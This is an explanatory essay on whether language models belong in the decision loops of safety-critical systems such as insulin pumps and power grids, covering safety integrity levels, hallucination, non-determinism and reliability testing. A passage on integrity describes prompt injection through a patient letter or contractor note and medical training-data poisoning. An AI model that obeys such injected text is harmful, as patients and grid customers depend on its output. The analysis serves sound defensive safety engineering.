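# Should language models be kept out of the decision loop of safety-critical systems such as medical devices and power grids?

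## The decision loop and the places a language model can occupy in it

A safety-critical system, such as an insulin pump, power grid, chemical reactor or aircraft autopilot, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Software has run such systems for decades, and most of it was written for one narrow job and checked at length before use. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on huge amounts of text, but a single model can summarise an alarm log, draft a treatment plan or write control code.

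In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). OT is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The advice appears in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). How much this advice rules out depends on what counts as a safety decision and where in the system the model is used.

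### Control loops and safety functions

Engineers describe the control of a physical process as a loop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the parts in its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a target, called the set point, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command, the process changes, and the sensor measures the result. Loops can be nested, with a slow supervisory loop choosing the set point for a faster one. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. "Decision loop" is a broader term for this cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, whether a computer or a person decides.

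Most loops exist to make a process run well. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says in its guidance on control systems that companies install process control mainly for economic reasons. Process control keeps the plant within its normal operating limits, and protection is a separate job. A trip detects that the process has passed a set limit and returns it to a safe state. An interlock blocks any command that might start a hazard, whether it came from an operator or the control system. Both are safety functions, meaning actions that bring a process to a safe state or keep it there. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) gives a typical example in an overview of IEC 61508, its general standard for such functions. To prevent a pressure vessel from rupturing, a certain valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. According to IEC (2022), a complete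 requirement must also state how dependably this must happen, on a scale of four safety integrity levels.

Designers usually keep protection separate from ordinary control, so that a control system failure does not disable the protection. This separation allows the ordinary controller to be fairly fallible. HSE tells companies to treat the controller's failure as something that can start an accident, and never to count the controller as a defence against one. It also rejects any claim that the controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years.

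### Verification, validation and the assurance case

Verifying a system means checking that it meets its written specification, while validating it means checking that it does what people need in real use. An engineer verifies a low blood sugar alarm by confirming that it sounds whenever the sensor reads below the written threshold. The alarm can pass that check and still fail validation, which means finding out whether that threshold, with that sensor and that sound, wakes a sleeping person in time to eat something.

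Experience in aviation suggests that the failures occur in validation. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that the failures behind modern aircraft accidents lay in the software's safety requirements, and that no accident came from a failure to verify the software against them. Its example is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Verification and validation both feed into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Whoever must decide whether to put the system into service can challenge that argument step by step.

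Bloomfield and Rushby also hold that safety is a property of a whole system in its environment. The US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane. By the same reasoning, nobody can judge whether a language model is safe without knowing what it is connected to and what happens to its output.

### How a language model produces text

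*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has score z_i, its probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that spreads the probability out when high and concentrates it on the top-scoring tokens when low. A decoder then picks one token, often by a pseudo-random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible sequences of twenty tokens.

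The draw is the obvious reason why the same input can give different outputs. Setting the temperature to 0 removes it, because the decoder then takes the highest-scoring token, but outputs still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The resulting tiny change in the scores can change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. According to *GYROval* (2026), the lab's own test produced 80 different completions in 1,000 runs at temperature 0. After the lab made the arithmetic independent of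 batch size, all 1,000 runs agreed.

So an engineer who controls the whole installation can make the model's output repeatable, with some loss of speed. This is useful because a fault is easier to study when it can be reproduced. But a repeatable model can still be wrong in the same way every time, and an operating plant or a patient rarely supplies exactly the same input twice.

The more serious problem is hallucination, which usually means output that is plausible but false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it persists because most tests of models penalise admitting uncertainty, so a model tuned to score well learns to guess. Definitions of the term differ. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that a model hallucinates when its output implies something false according to a chosen reference, and the choice of reference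 matters a great deal in a safety-critical system. If a glucose sensor has drifted and a model summarises its log correctly, the summary is accurate relative to the log but false relative to the patient's actual blood glucose, which is what the insulin will change.

### Six positions

In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey how researchers have connected language models to control systems, and order the approaches by how closely the model is coupled to the fast loop. Guarantees weaken as the coupling gets closer. Du and Chan say little about the person who reads the model's output, who matters a great deal in a hospital or a control room. When that person is included, a model can hold six positions, listed here from the furthest from the process to the nearest.

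A language model used as an *engineering tool* drafts requirements, code or tests for engineers to check, and is not used once the system is running. Du and Chan find that this use offers the strongest guarantees, because ordinary verification methods apply to the finished code no matter what wrote it. *Culture Clashes* (2026), an analysis of such uses in safety-critical systems engineering, describes the tools as still prone to errors, so the drafts need checking.

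A *summariser* condenses measurements or records for a person and recommends nothing. An *adviser* recommends an action, and a person decides. A *proposer* sends its action to a gate, a simple verified component that accepts or rejects each proposal by fixed rules, so no person needs to be present. A *controller* acts on the process directly. In the last position, the model is itself the *safety function*, and its output trips the breaker or stops the pump.

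Language models are too slow for some of these positions in some systems. Du and Chan put them on a timescale of seconds to minutes, which rules them out of any loop that must close in milliseconds but leaves many slower loops available. Du and Chan prefer to have a slow model supervise a fast, certified controller. They say this arrangement reflects what engineers can prove today and do not claim that the limit is permanent.

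### Two running examples

In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and may make too little of it. Some people therefore take insulin by injection or from a pump. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does its damage mostly over years, while too much can cause confusion, unconsciousness or death within hours. The decision loop consists of measuring blood sugar, choosing a dose and delivering it.

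The other example is an operator in a grid control room who sees that a transmission line is carrying more current than its rating allows. The line heats up and sags, and may touch a tree. The operator can turn some generators down and others up, switch other lines, or cut off some customers. Information reaches the control room through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. In one arrangement NIST describes, the system polls its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds. Protective relays at the substations have their own programming and can disconnect a line without waiting for the control room.

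| Position | Insulin dosing | Overloaded line |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering tool | Drafts dosing software that engineers verify before release | Drafts relay settings that engineers check before use |
| Summariser | Condenses two weeks of glucose readings for the doctor | Condenses a screen of alarms for the operator |
| Adviser | Suggests a dose; the patient or doctor decides | Suggests which generators to turn down; the operator decides |
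| Proposer | Sends a dose to the pump, where a gate rejects anything above a fixed limit | Sends a switching command, which a gate rejects if it would overload another line |
| Controller | Sets the pump's delivery rate | Adjusts the generators |
| Safety function | Halts the pump when blood sugar falls too low | Disconnects the line before it fails |

An insulin pump has a safe state that is easy to reach, because stopping it is usually tolerable for a while. A grid has no comparable safe state. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line, but its current immediately shifts to neighbouring lines and may overload them too, which is how a local fault can grow into a blackout.

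### What "in the loop" leaves open

Safety engineering practice suggests that a language model is in the decision loop even if it only summarises information for a person. People who want language models kept out of the loop often still allow them to summarise, assuming that a summariser is outside it. That is true in the narrow sense that a summary doesn't directly operate equipment such as valves. But NIST classes a system whose sensors report only to a screen read by a person as operational technology "with a human in the loop", because the screen is there to get somebody to act. IEC lists decision support tools among its examples of safety-related systems, when errors in their results affect safety.

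British practice is the most explicit. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers alarms that protect against a major accident only if an operator responds. The sensor, alarm, operator and the valve the operator closes form one function. A company that credits this function with cutting the risk more than tenfold must treat all of it as a safety instrumented system. Under HSE's guidance on control systems, the supporting hardware and software need the same integrity as the function they serve.

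If a model summarises alarms for an operator and leaves out the one that mattered, the operator does nothing, and the safety function fails just as it would with a broken sensor. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI may miss safety-related information because the AI missed it. A model can be considered inside the loop if anything that happens to the process depends on what it wrote. A summary that nobody acts on is therefore outside the loop, while one that steers an operator's next move is inside it, and is also inside a safety function if the operator's response is itself the protection. The six positions describe how a model's output reaches the process but not how much depends on that output, so a summariser in a control room may carry more risk than a controller that adjusts an office's temperature.

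### The strong and the weak form of the thesis

The strong form of the thesis is that no language model belongs anywhere in the decision loop of a safety-critical system. This excludes every role except that of engineering tool, because even a summary is part of the loop if someone acts on it. The weaker form is that no language model belongs in the safety function. A model might then advise on an insulin dose or even set it, provided that something else stops the pump when blood sugar falls. The familiar rule that a model may summarise but must not decide lies between the two.

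The position of CISA and its partners is closer to the weak form. They object to language models making safety decisions, but they describe AI recommendations that support operators as an ordinary use, and they ask for a limit on AI actively controlling equipment without a human in the loop. Their objection can still be read broadly, because by "safety" they mean functional safety, which according to HSE's *Functional safety* can depend on alarm systems and basic process control as well as dedicated trips.

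Applying the weak form also requires identifying which parts of a system perform a safety function. HSE gives the example of an automatic sequence that mixes chemicals which would react dangerously in the wrong proportions. If nothing else prevents a wrong mixture, the sequence is performing a safety function even if it was designed as ordinary control, and HSE requires a separate measure of sufficient integrity. The same reasoning applies to an insulin pump. A model that sets the dose counts as a controller only if some independent part of the system can catch an overdose. Otherwise the patient's safety depends on the model, and both the weak and strong forms of the thesis exclude it.

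## The argument that language models are low-integrity components

*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) cites poor performance and hallucination as reasons to keep language models away from surgical robots, nuclear reactors and planes. That argument weakens as the models improve. A stronger argument is based on integrity, the degree of justified confidence that a component will do what its users require when they require it. A component that has worked well for years still lacks integrity if nobody has good grounds for expecting it to work tomorrow.

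In February 2025 this argument came up on the System Safety mailing list, where safety engineers debate their methods. Chambers (2025), in *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, drew on about fifty years' work with computer control. Chambers knew of no prescribed measures for evaluating the safety integrity of a language model. Its makers do not understand its behaviour, the post continued, and have not documented how it should work in a specification that anyone could validate. Chambers was writing about Tesla's driving software and treated it as a language model, although a network that steers from video is a different kind of system. Applied to language models proper, the argument runs as follows:

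1. A component needs integrity to match the harm that its failure can cause.
2. A component has integrity only if engineers have a specification for it, a design they can trace to that specification, and evidence that the finished component meets it.
3. Language models lack these things.
4. A component with little integrity must not steer a function that needs a lot.
5. So a language model must neither make nor steer a decision whose failure could cause serious harm.

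The first premise is the principle behind graded safety standards. The second and third are Chambers's. The fourth comes from computer security and from industrial rules on mixing software of different quality.

### Matching integrity to harm

IEC 61508 quantifies the first premise with four safety integrity levels (SILs). It uses two scales because some safety functions act rarely and others act all the time. For a function that acts at most once a year, a threshold given by the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, the measure is the average probability that it fails when needed. For a function that acts more often, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. PR electronics, a maker of signal equipment, lists the ranges on a reference poster.

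| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit in plain terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 1 in 10 demands, or 1 in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 1 in 100 demands, or 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1 in 1,000 demands, or 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 1 in 10,000 demands, or 1 in 100 million hours |

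The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on the risk. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* states that when demands are rare, the permitted probability of failure per demand is h/d, where h is the tolerable rate of accidents and d is the rate of demands. If the pressure in a vessel reaches a dangerous level once in 10 years, and the company will tolerate a rupture once in 2,000 years, the relief function's permitted probability of failure is 0.0005/0.1 = 0.005, which corresponds to SIL 2.

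The limit applies to the whole function. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* instructs engineers to add up the hourly dangerous failure rates of every component in the chain. If a sensor, a logic unit and a breaker together fail dangerously 7 × 10^-7 times an hour, they fit within SIL 2. Adding a language model that made one dangerous error in 10,000 hours would raise the total to about 10^-4, ten times the upper limit for SIL 1.

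A low measured failure rate is not enough to qualify a component for a safety integrity level (SIL). *SIL Methodology*, from the automation company ABB, explains that a successful claim relies on the whole safety lifecycle, including the hazard assessment and the safety requirements. At SIL 1, the lowest level, a function that acts rarely may fail on almost one demand in ten, and a good model might beat that rate on many tasks without meeting these other requirements.

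Bloomfield and Rushby qualify the first premise. They hold that if engineers can provide only weak assurance for one component, the architecture must generally include another that compensates. How much integrity a component needs therefore depends on what else in the system can prevent its failure from causing harm.

### Random and systematic failure

Nobody can predict when a particular valve will corrode through or a particular chip will burn out, but a manufacturer with thousands of them in service can estimate how often it happens. Engineers call this random hardware failure. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of workshop slides from the 61508 Association, an industry group, describes safety integrity level (SIL) calculations as quantifying this kind of failure. Fitting a second valve helps because two valves rarely corrode through in the same hour.

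A systematic failure comes from a fault in the design. It recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it recur, and a second copy of the component gives no protection because it contains the same fault. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. Standards such as IEC 61508 therefore control them mainly by setting requirements for how companies specify, write and check the code, with stricter requirements at higher safety integrity levels.

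A language model's errors are systematic even when its words are sampled at random, because training fixes the probabilities they are sampled from. If those probabilities favour a wrong dose for patients with a rare combination of illnesses, every hospital's copy of the model will favour it, and taking a majority vote among three copies will not reliably remove the error.

Paul Sherwood of the software company Codethink disputes the second premise, that integrity has to come from specification and design. Codethink's talk slides, *The Trustable Software Framework* (2025), describe modern multi-core systems as non-deterministic hardware running software that nobody can fully specify. In *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood* (2025), Sherwood reports that such software behaves randomly, and proposes measuring its failure rate with a confidence interval. The disagreement is partly about words. A fault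 can be permanent in the design while the inputs that trigger it arrive at random, so it makes sense to give software a failure rate without assuming that it wears out.

The substantive question is whether measurement can replace knowledge of the design. The safety consultant Peter Ladkin told Sherwood that a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini had shown that statistics cannot establish in advance that software meets safety integrity level (SIL) 2 or above. Jones (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, read the paper differently. The paper also finds that arguments from good engineering practice usually cannot demonstrate very high dependability, and Jones asked which techniques could.

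That is a problem for the second premise. Rolf Johansson and Phil Koopman, in a paper that Chambers was answering, accept that standards tend to make systems safer but add that nobody knows exactly how. Chambers disagrees, having seen companies write down requirements, control versions and pay for independent checks because their contracts required the standards. This evidence comes from experience at several companies, without a controlled comparison. The second premise is best read as a claim about track record. Engineers have so far obtained working critical software through specification and traceable design, but this does not prove that there is no other way.

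### What language models lack

A general-purpose model has no specification in the engineering sense, because nobody can write down the right output for every possible text. But a particular use of the model can have one, as when a grid company requires that every switching suggestion name a real breaker and leave no other line overloaded. Bloomfield and Rushby assign hazard analysis and safety requirements to the developers of the application, since the model's maker does not know where customers will use it.

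The lack of a traceable design is harder to remedy. In conventional software, an engineer can find the lines that implement a requirement and trace any line back to the requirement it serves. A language model's behavior depends on billions of numerical weights set during training, and nobody can identify the ones that implement "do not recommend insulin when blood sugar is low". Ladkin writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) that none of the people he knows who are working on the third edition of IEC 61508 sees how a deep neural network could meet the standard's software requirements.

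*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on web research and simulated customer service, running each task five times. Over that period, accuracy improved considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Models often failed to repeat a success on the same task, and many did worse when the researchers reworded the instruction. The newest models broke the rules of the customer service task less often, and their stated confidence matched their results better. These agents were not built to run equipment, so we can infer little from the results about any particular control task, but they show that a model's ability to do a task is poor evidence that it will do it every time.

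So the third premise holds firmly for traceable design. It holds for specification when applied to the model itself, but not for every use of the model. Whether it holds for evidence depends on how much evidence the use requires.

### Low-integrity data in a high-integrity function

The fourth premise extends the argument from language models that make decisions to those that only supply information. Its classic statement is a computer security model that Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation wrote in the 1970s. Biba's model gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. A program may not read data below its own level or write to anything above it, so information can flow from more trusted places to less trusted ones but not the other way. In a looser variant, a program may read anything, but reading lower-level data drops its own level to match.

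Industrial engineers have a related requirement called freedom from interference. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines it as the absence of failures that cascade from one element to another and could violate a safety requirement. If an insulin pump runs a food diary and its dosing program on one chip, the engineers must show that the diary cannot overwrite the dosing program's memory, take up its processor time or corrupt the messages it receives.

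Separation of this kind does not protect against wrong data. If the dosing program reads a carbohydrate estimate from the diary, and the estimate arrives intact but is wrong, the patient gets the wrong dose without any interference having occurred. Biba's rule prevents this by forbidding the dosing program to read the estimate at all. Applied strictly, the rule would also forbid much useful engineering, so designers usually make an exception for a trusted component, which may inspect low-integrity data and pass on whatever meets fixed criteria. For the pump, this component could reject any estimate above a set limit.

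The rule is hard to apply to language models because they take instructions and data in the same form. A program that reads a patient's letter treats it as data, but a language model receives the letter and the hospital's instructions as one sequence of tokens and computes its next token from all of it. Someone who can write in the letter can therefore add a sentence that changes what the model does, which is called prompt injection. StarFish Medical's *Using AI In Medical Devices* warns that prompt injection can get past both a model's safety training and the limits its developers have set. The same could happen in a control room if a contractor's free-text note reached a model that summarises alarms. By Biba's looser rule, the model's output deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy text in its input.

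Low-integrity data can also enter during training. According to NYU Langone, a study in *Nature Medicine* found that replacing as little as 0.001 percent of a model's training data with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm. A hospital has no way to vet a model's training data, even if it vets every document it gives the model.

*PerMIT* (2026) tries to restore Biba's separation outside the model. It divides an AI agent into a quarantined reader and a protected model with its own restricted view, and retrieves material for the agent from a trusted store. Its basic safety theorems depend on assumptions about trust and on the rules of the surrounding program, and do not require estimating how the models will behave. This keeps the guarantee in ordinary software, which people can analyse, but the design cannot make the protected model's own answers correct.

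An unannounced update to a language model amounts to an outside party writing into a high-integrity function, which Biba's second rule forbids. Many companies use a model that runs on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without the customer noticing. The evidence in an assurance case covers only the version that engineers tested. Bloomfield and Rushby name the distribution of updates as a hazard in its own right and cite the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024, when one faulty update to a security product disabled millions of computers.

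Silent updates are much easier to prevent than prompt injection. A company can run a fixed copy of a model on its own machines and repeat its tests before accepting a new version. Prompt injection results from how the models process text, but a company can limit it by controlling what reaches the model and what the model's output can do.

### Dependability and trustworthiness

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, distinguish two perspectives on how engineers should treat an opaque component. From the dependability perspective, the people who build and assess a critical system must understand almost completely how it works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They cannot understand a machine-learning component this well, because nobody can analyse the trained network and tests cover only a fraction of the situations it will meet. Engineers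 therefore treat the network as untrusted and rely on safeguards outside it. From the trustworthiness perspective, developers can gain some confidence in the component itself by testing, analysing, restricting or retraining it.

Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both views and describe a continuum between them, but they are closer to the dependability end. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they recommend engineering systems that use AI safely instead of pursuing "safe AI". Some of their reasons are stronger than this position needs. Their 2024 paper calls language models completely unpredictable because they have no model of the world, though it allows that implicit models may emerge in training. A dependability engineer doesn't have to settle whether language models have a world model, because it is enough that nobody can yet demonstrate what they will do.

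Guarding also has drawbacks. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car whose main system correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple radar-based emergency brake detects only an obstruction and stops the car hard, perhaps causing a rear-end collision.

A guard also needs something it can check. Chambers points out that separate safety monitors worked for chemical reactors because ordinary instruments could establish the reactor's state, whereas a car needs AI just to interpret the road. Insulin dosing and line loading look suitable for such monitors, since a glucose sensor and a current meter give numbers that a simple program can compare with a limit. Alarm log summaries look much less suitable. No simple program can tell whether a summary has left out the alarm that mattered, because deciding which alarm matters was the model's job. From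 the dependability perspective, a model that proposes a number can therefore be easier to accept than one that writes a summary.

The trustworthiness side disputes the third premise, at least where that premise denies that useful evidence about a model can exist. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) include a separate argument about the general-purpose model in the safety case for a whole system, supported by evaluations, independent audits and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. They combine it with an argument about redundancy, monitoring and human oversight, so the case does not rest on the model argument alone. They also concede that safety cases in general lack robust evidence of their effectiveness.

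Those who argue that language models are low-integrity components do not yet have a scale for grading that integrity. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) observes that aviation and car making matured once graded assurance levels let one organisation rely on another's evidence, and that AI agents are only beginning this process. Until such levels exist for AI, a hospital that reads a favourable evaluation of a model has no agreed way to tell which decisions the evaluation justifies giving to the model.

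### "The same can be said about humans"

Derek Jones, who writes on evidence-based software engineering, objected to the second premise. Chambers had argued that language models have no prescribed measures of integrity, that nobody fully understands how they work, and that nobody has a specification for them. In *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, Jones (2025) answered each point with "The same can be said about humans." If integrity requires a specification and a traceable design, then pilots and doctors lack integrity in this sense too, yet they make safety decisions every day.

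The usual answer is that society has other grounds for trusting people. A grid operator passes examinations and works under supervision before taking a shift alone. An examination covers only a small sample of situations, but an employer can infer a good deal from it because human abilities tend to occur together in familiar ways. Someone who handles ten faults well will probably handle the eleventh. The results of Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this inference is weaker for language models, which may succeed at a task and then fail when someone rewords it.

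Track record also matters, and designers have studied for decades how operators get tired and misread displays. Operators' mistakes are also fairly independent of one another, whereas ten thousand copies of one model share the same faults. PSM Report's commentary *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety* adds that experienced staff can adapt when a procedure does not fit the emergency, and expresses doubt that language models can. This is an opinion based on practice, and a fair comparison would have to test both in the same emergencies.

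Accountability is the weakest of the three grounds. A model cannot lose a licence as a doctor can, but Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, argues that computers are held to account more strictly, because their owners can record everything they do and reprogram them at the first sign of trouble. Responsibility also need not rest with the model, since the company that installs it can answer for it as it does for a valve. Thomas (2023), in *AI and the virtuous test Oracle*, holds that whoever creates a risk should control it and provide evidence of having done so, and that AI does not change this.

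These replies explain why a licensed person is allowed to do things that an untested model is not. They do not show that people are safer at any given task, and a model could in time acquire its own track record. Jones also has more support in safety engineering than Chambers conceded. HSE credits an operator's response to an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which puts an unaided person no higher than the bottom of the SIL table. Engineers already treat people as useful components of limited integrity and put guards such as interlocks around them, which is a precedent for treating language models the same way.

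### How much non-determinism proves

Some authors base the argument on the fact that the same input can produce different outputs. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, a 2025 conference paper listed by Fraunhofer, gives the models' non-determinism as the reason they need careful human oversight. This alone is a poor reason, because different outputs can all be safe. For example, if turning down either of two generators would relieve an overloaded line, a model could pick one today and the other tomorrow and be safe both times.

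Neither repeatable nor variable models are inherently safer, because safety depends on how likely an output is to be unsafe. A repeatable model always gives the same output for the same input, so the uncertainty is about which inputs lead to unsafe outputs. With a variable model, each input has its own probability of producing an unsafe output.

Rabanser and colleagues score how consistently a model performs a task. If the model succeeds with probability p, its score is (2p − 1)^2. A model that always succeeds scores 1, and so does a model that always fails, while a model that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64. In their tests, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

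Variation does make assurance more work. A model that passes a test once may fail it the next time, so engineers must repeat each test. This justifies demanding more evidence, but it doesn't justify excluding language models as a class, because the same reasoning would also exclude the multi-core software that Sherwood describes.

### Which form of the thesis follows

The first three premises support the weak form of the thesis, that language models should be kept out of the safety function. Nobody can currently trace a language model's design or show that the model meets the levels in the SIL table, so it should not be the last safeguard protecting a person from a hazard.

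The strong form, which bars models from the whole decision loop, requires the strictest version of the fourth premise, with no exception for data that a trusted component has checked. Some advice goes that far. StarFish Medical's rule of thumb for high-risk systems is that no generated text should reach the user, not even a summary. But the strict version would also bar human operators and ordinary process controllers, which have limited integrity and steer dangerous processes. Industry allows this because interlocks and trips work whatever the operator or controller does. Consistency requires the same exception for a language model whose output passes through a check of sufficient integrity, or whose errors an independent safety function can contain.

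The weak form of the argument differs from the rule that a model may summarise but must not decide. It can allow a model to set an insulin dose within verified limits, but it forbids a model from filtering alarms when the operator's response is the only protection.

The weak form may not be permanent either, because it depends on what engineers can show about the models. Ladkin reports that many of the people working on the new edition of IEC 61508 are also drafting ISO/IEC 22440, which will cover "encapsulated" neural networks in critical systems. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, the first part will set requirements for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI and for AI inside a safety function.

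## How much testing would show that a model is safe enough

Nobody can trace a language model's design to a specification, so most evidence of its integrity has to come from black-box testing, in which engineers feed it inputs and judge the outputs without examining what happens inside. The number of tests they need depends on how small a failure probability they want to claim, how confident they want to be, and how many failures they see.

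### Counting tests that pass

Suppose a grid company wants a model to recommend switching actions in emergencies, and each recommendation has the same unknown probability p of being dangerously wrong. If the tests are independent, the model passes N in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. With p at 0.01, it would pass 100 tests in a row 37 percent of the time, so 100 passes are weak evidence that p is below 0.01. It would pass 299 in a row just under 5 percent of the time, so if the model passes 299 tests without a failure, the company can claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below 0.01.

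In general, N must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, N is roughly 3/p. For 99 percent confidence it is roughly 4.6/p. A system that runs continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so the test must last about 3/λ hours. The table applies these formulas to the upper limit of each safety integrity level (SIL), which is the easiest claim to demonstrate within that level.

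| Level | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence | Failure-free continuous operation, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 29 | 44 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 299 | 459 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 34,000 years |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figures in rounded form. Assessors had told Ladkin about developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from a product's operating history and read off a SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood warn that this generally doesn't work, because the formula's conditions rarely hold.

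### What a failure costs

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test of the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The utility wanted 99 percent confidence that the software would fail less than once in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. If the software fails once during the test, the total rises to 6,636, and if it fails nine times, to nearly 19,000. At 95 percent confidence, the test takes about 3/p demands with no failures and about 4.74/p with one, where p is the maximum acceptable probability of failure per demand. For one failure in 1,000 demands, that is 2,995 and roughly 4,740.

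A regulator will not usually license a system with a known fault, so the developers must repair it and test again. Repeating the original test is too lenient, because a system that is retested enough times will eventually pass by luck, whatever its true failure probability. Littlewood and Wright's rule therefore counts the earlier failure against the repaired system. If the reactor software failed on the 1,000th demand, for example, the repaired version would have to pass another 5,635.

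Their rule assumes that the repair introduces no new fault. This is a poor assumption for a language model because developers often correct an error by rewording the model's instructions or training it further, and either can change its answers to unrelated questions. The repaired model needs a full set of new tests, and its assessors should know how many earlier versions failed.

### The limits described in 1993

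Two papers from 1993 made these numbers famous. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy under test would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average to 114 years.

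Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fit a curve to the software's failures as programmers fix its bugs, then extrapolate. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write versions of the software that vote on the output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Proving that versions fail independently takes as much testing as proving the whole system reliable. The same difficulty applies to a vote among different language models. Voting may well reduce errors, but multiplying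 the models' failure rates together doesn't show by how much unless the models are known to fail independently.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for how likely a system is to keep working after a period without failure. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system, the probability that it will survive another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, that observer would give the system a 50 percent chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 9 percent chance of surviving another 10,000.

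Ladkin and Jones read this paper differently when they argued over whether statistics can support a claim of SIL 2 or above. Littlewood and Strigini, who wrote it, have since sided with the looser reading. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that they had never set a fixed numerical limit and that it would be absurd to apply one limit to all systems. They added that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, so doubts about the testing equipment and the judging of results now mattered more. Ladkin's caution is still reasonable in a milder form. He and Littlewood see "significant obstacles" to relying on testing alone from SIL 2 upwards.

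### What earlier evidence adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods combine what they already believe with the test results, but it is hard to state a belief about every possible failure probability. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and then calculates the worst conclusion consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived a general formula for the probability that software will handle its next m demands without failing.

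Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure, before any testing, that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. In the worst case, that belief implies a 67 percent chance that the system will handle the next 3,000 demands without failing. If it then passes 3,000 tests, Salako and Muhammad's formula raises that chance only to about 72 percent, so most of the confidence comes from what the assessor believed before testing.

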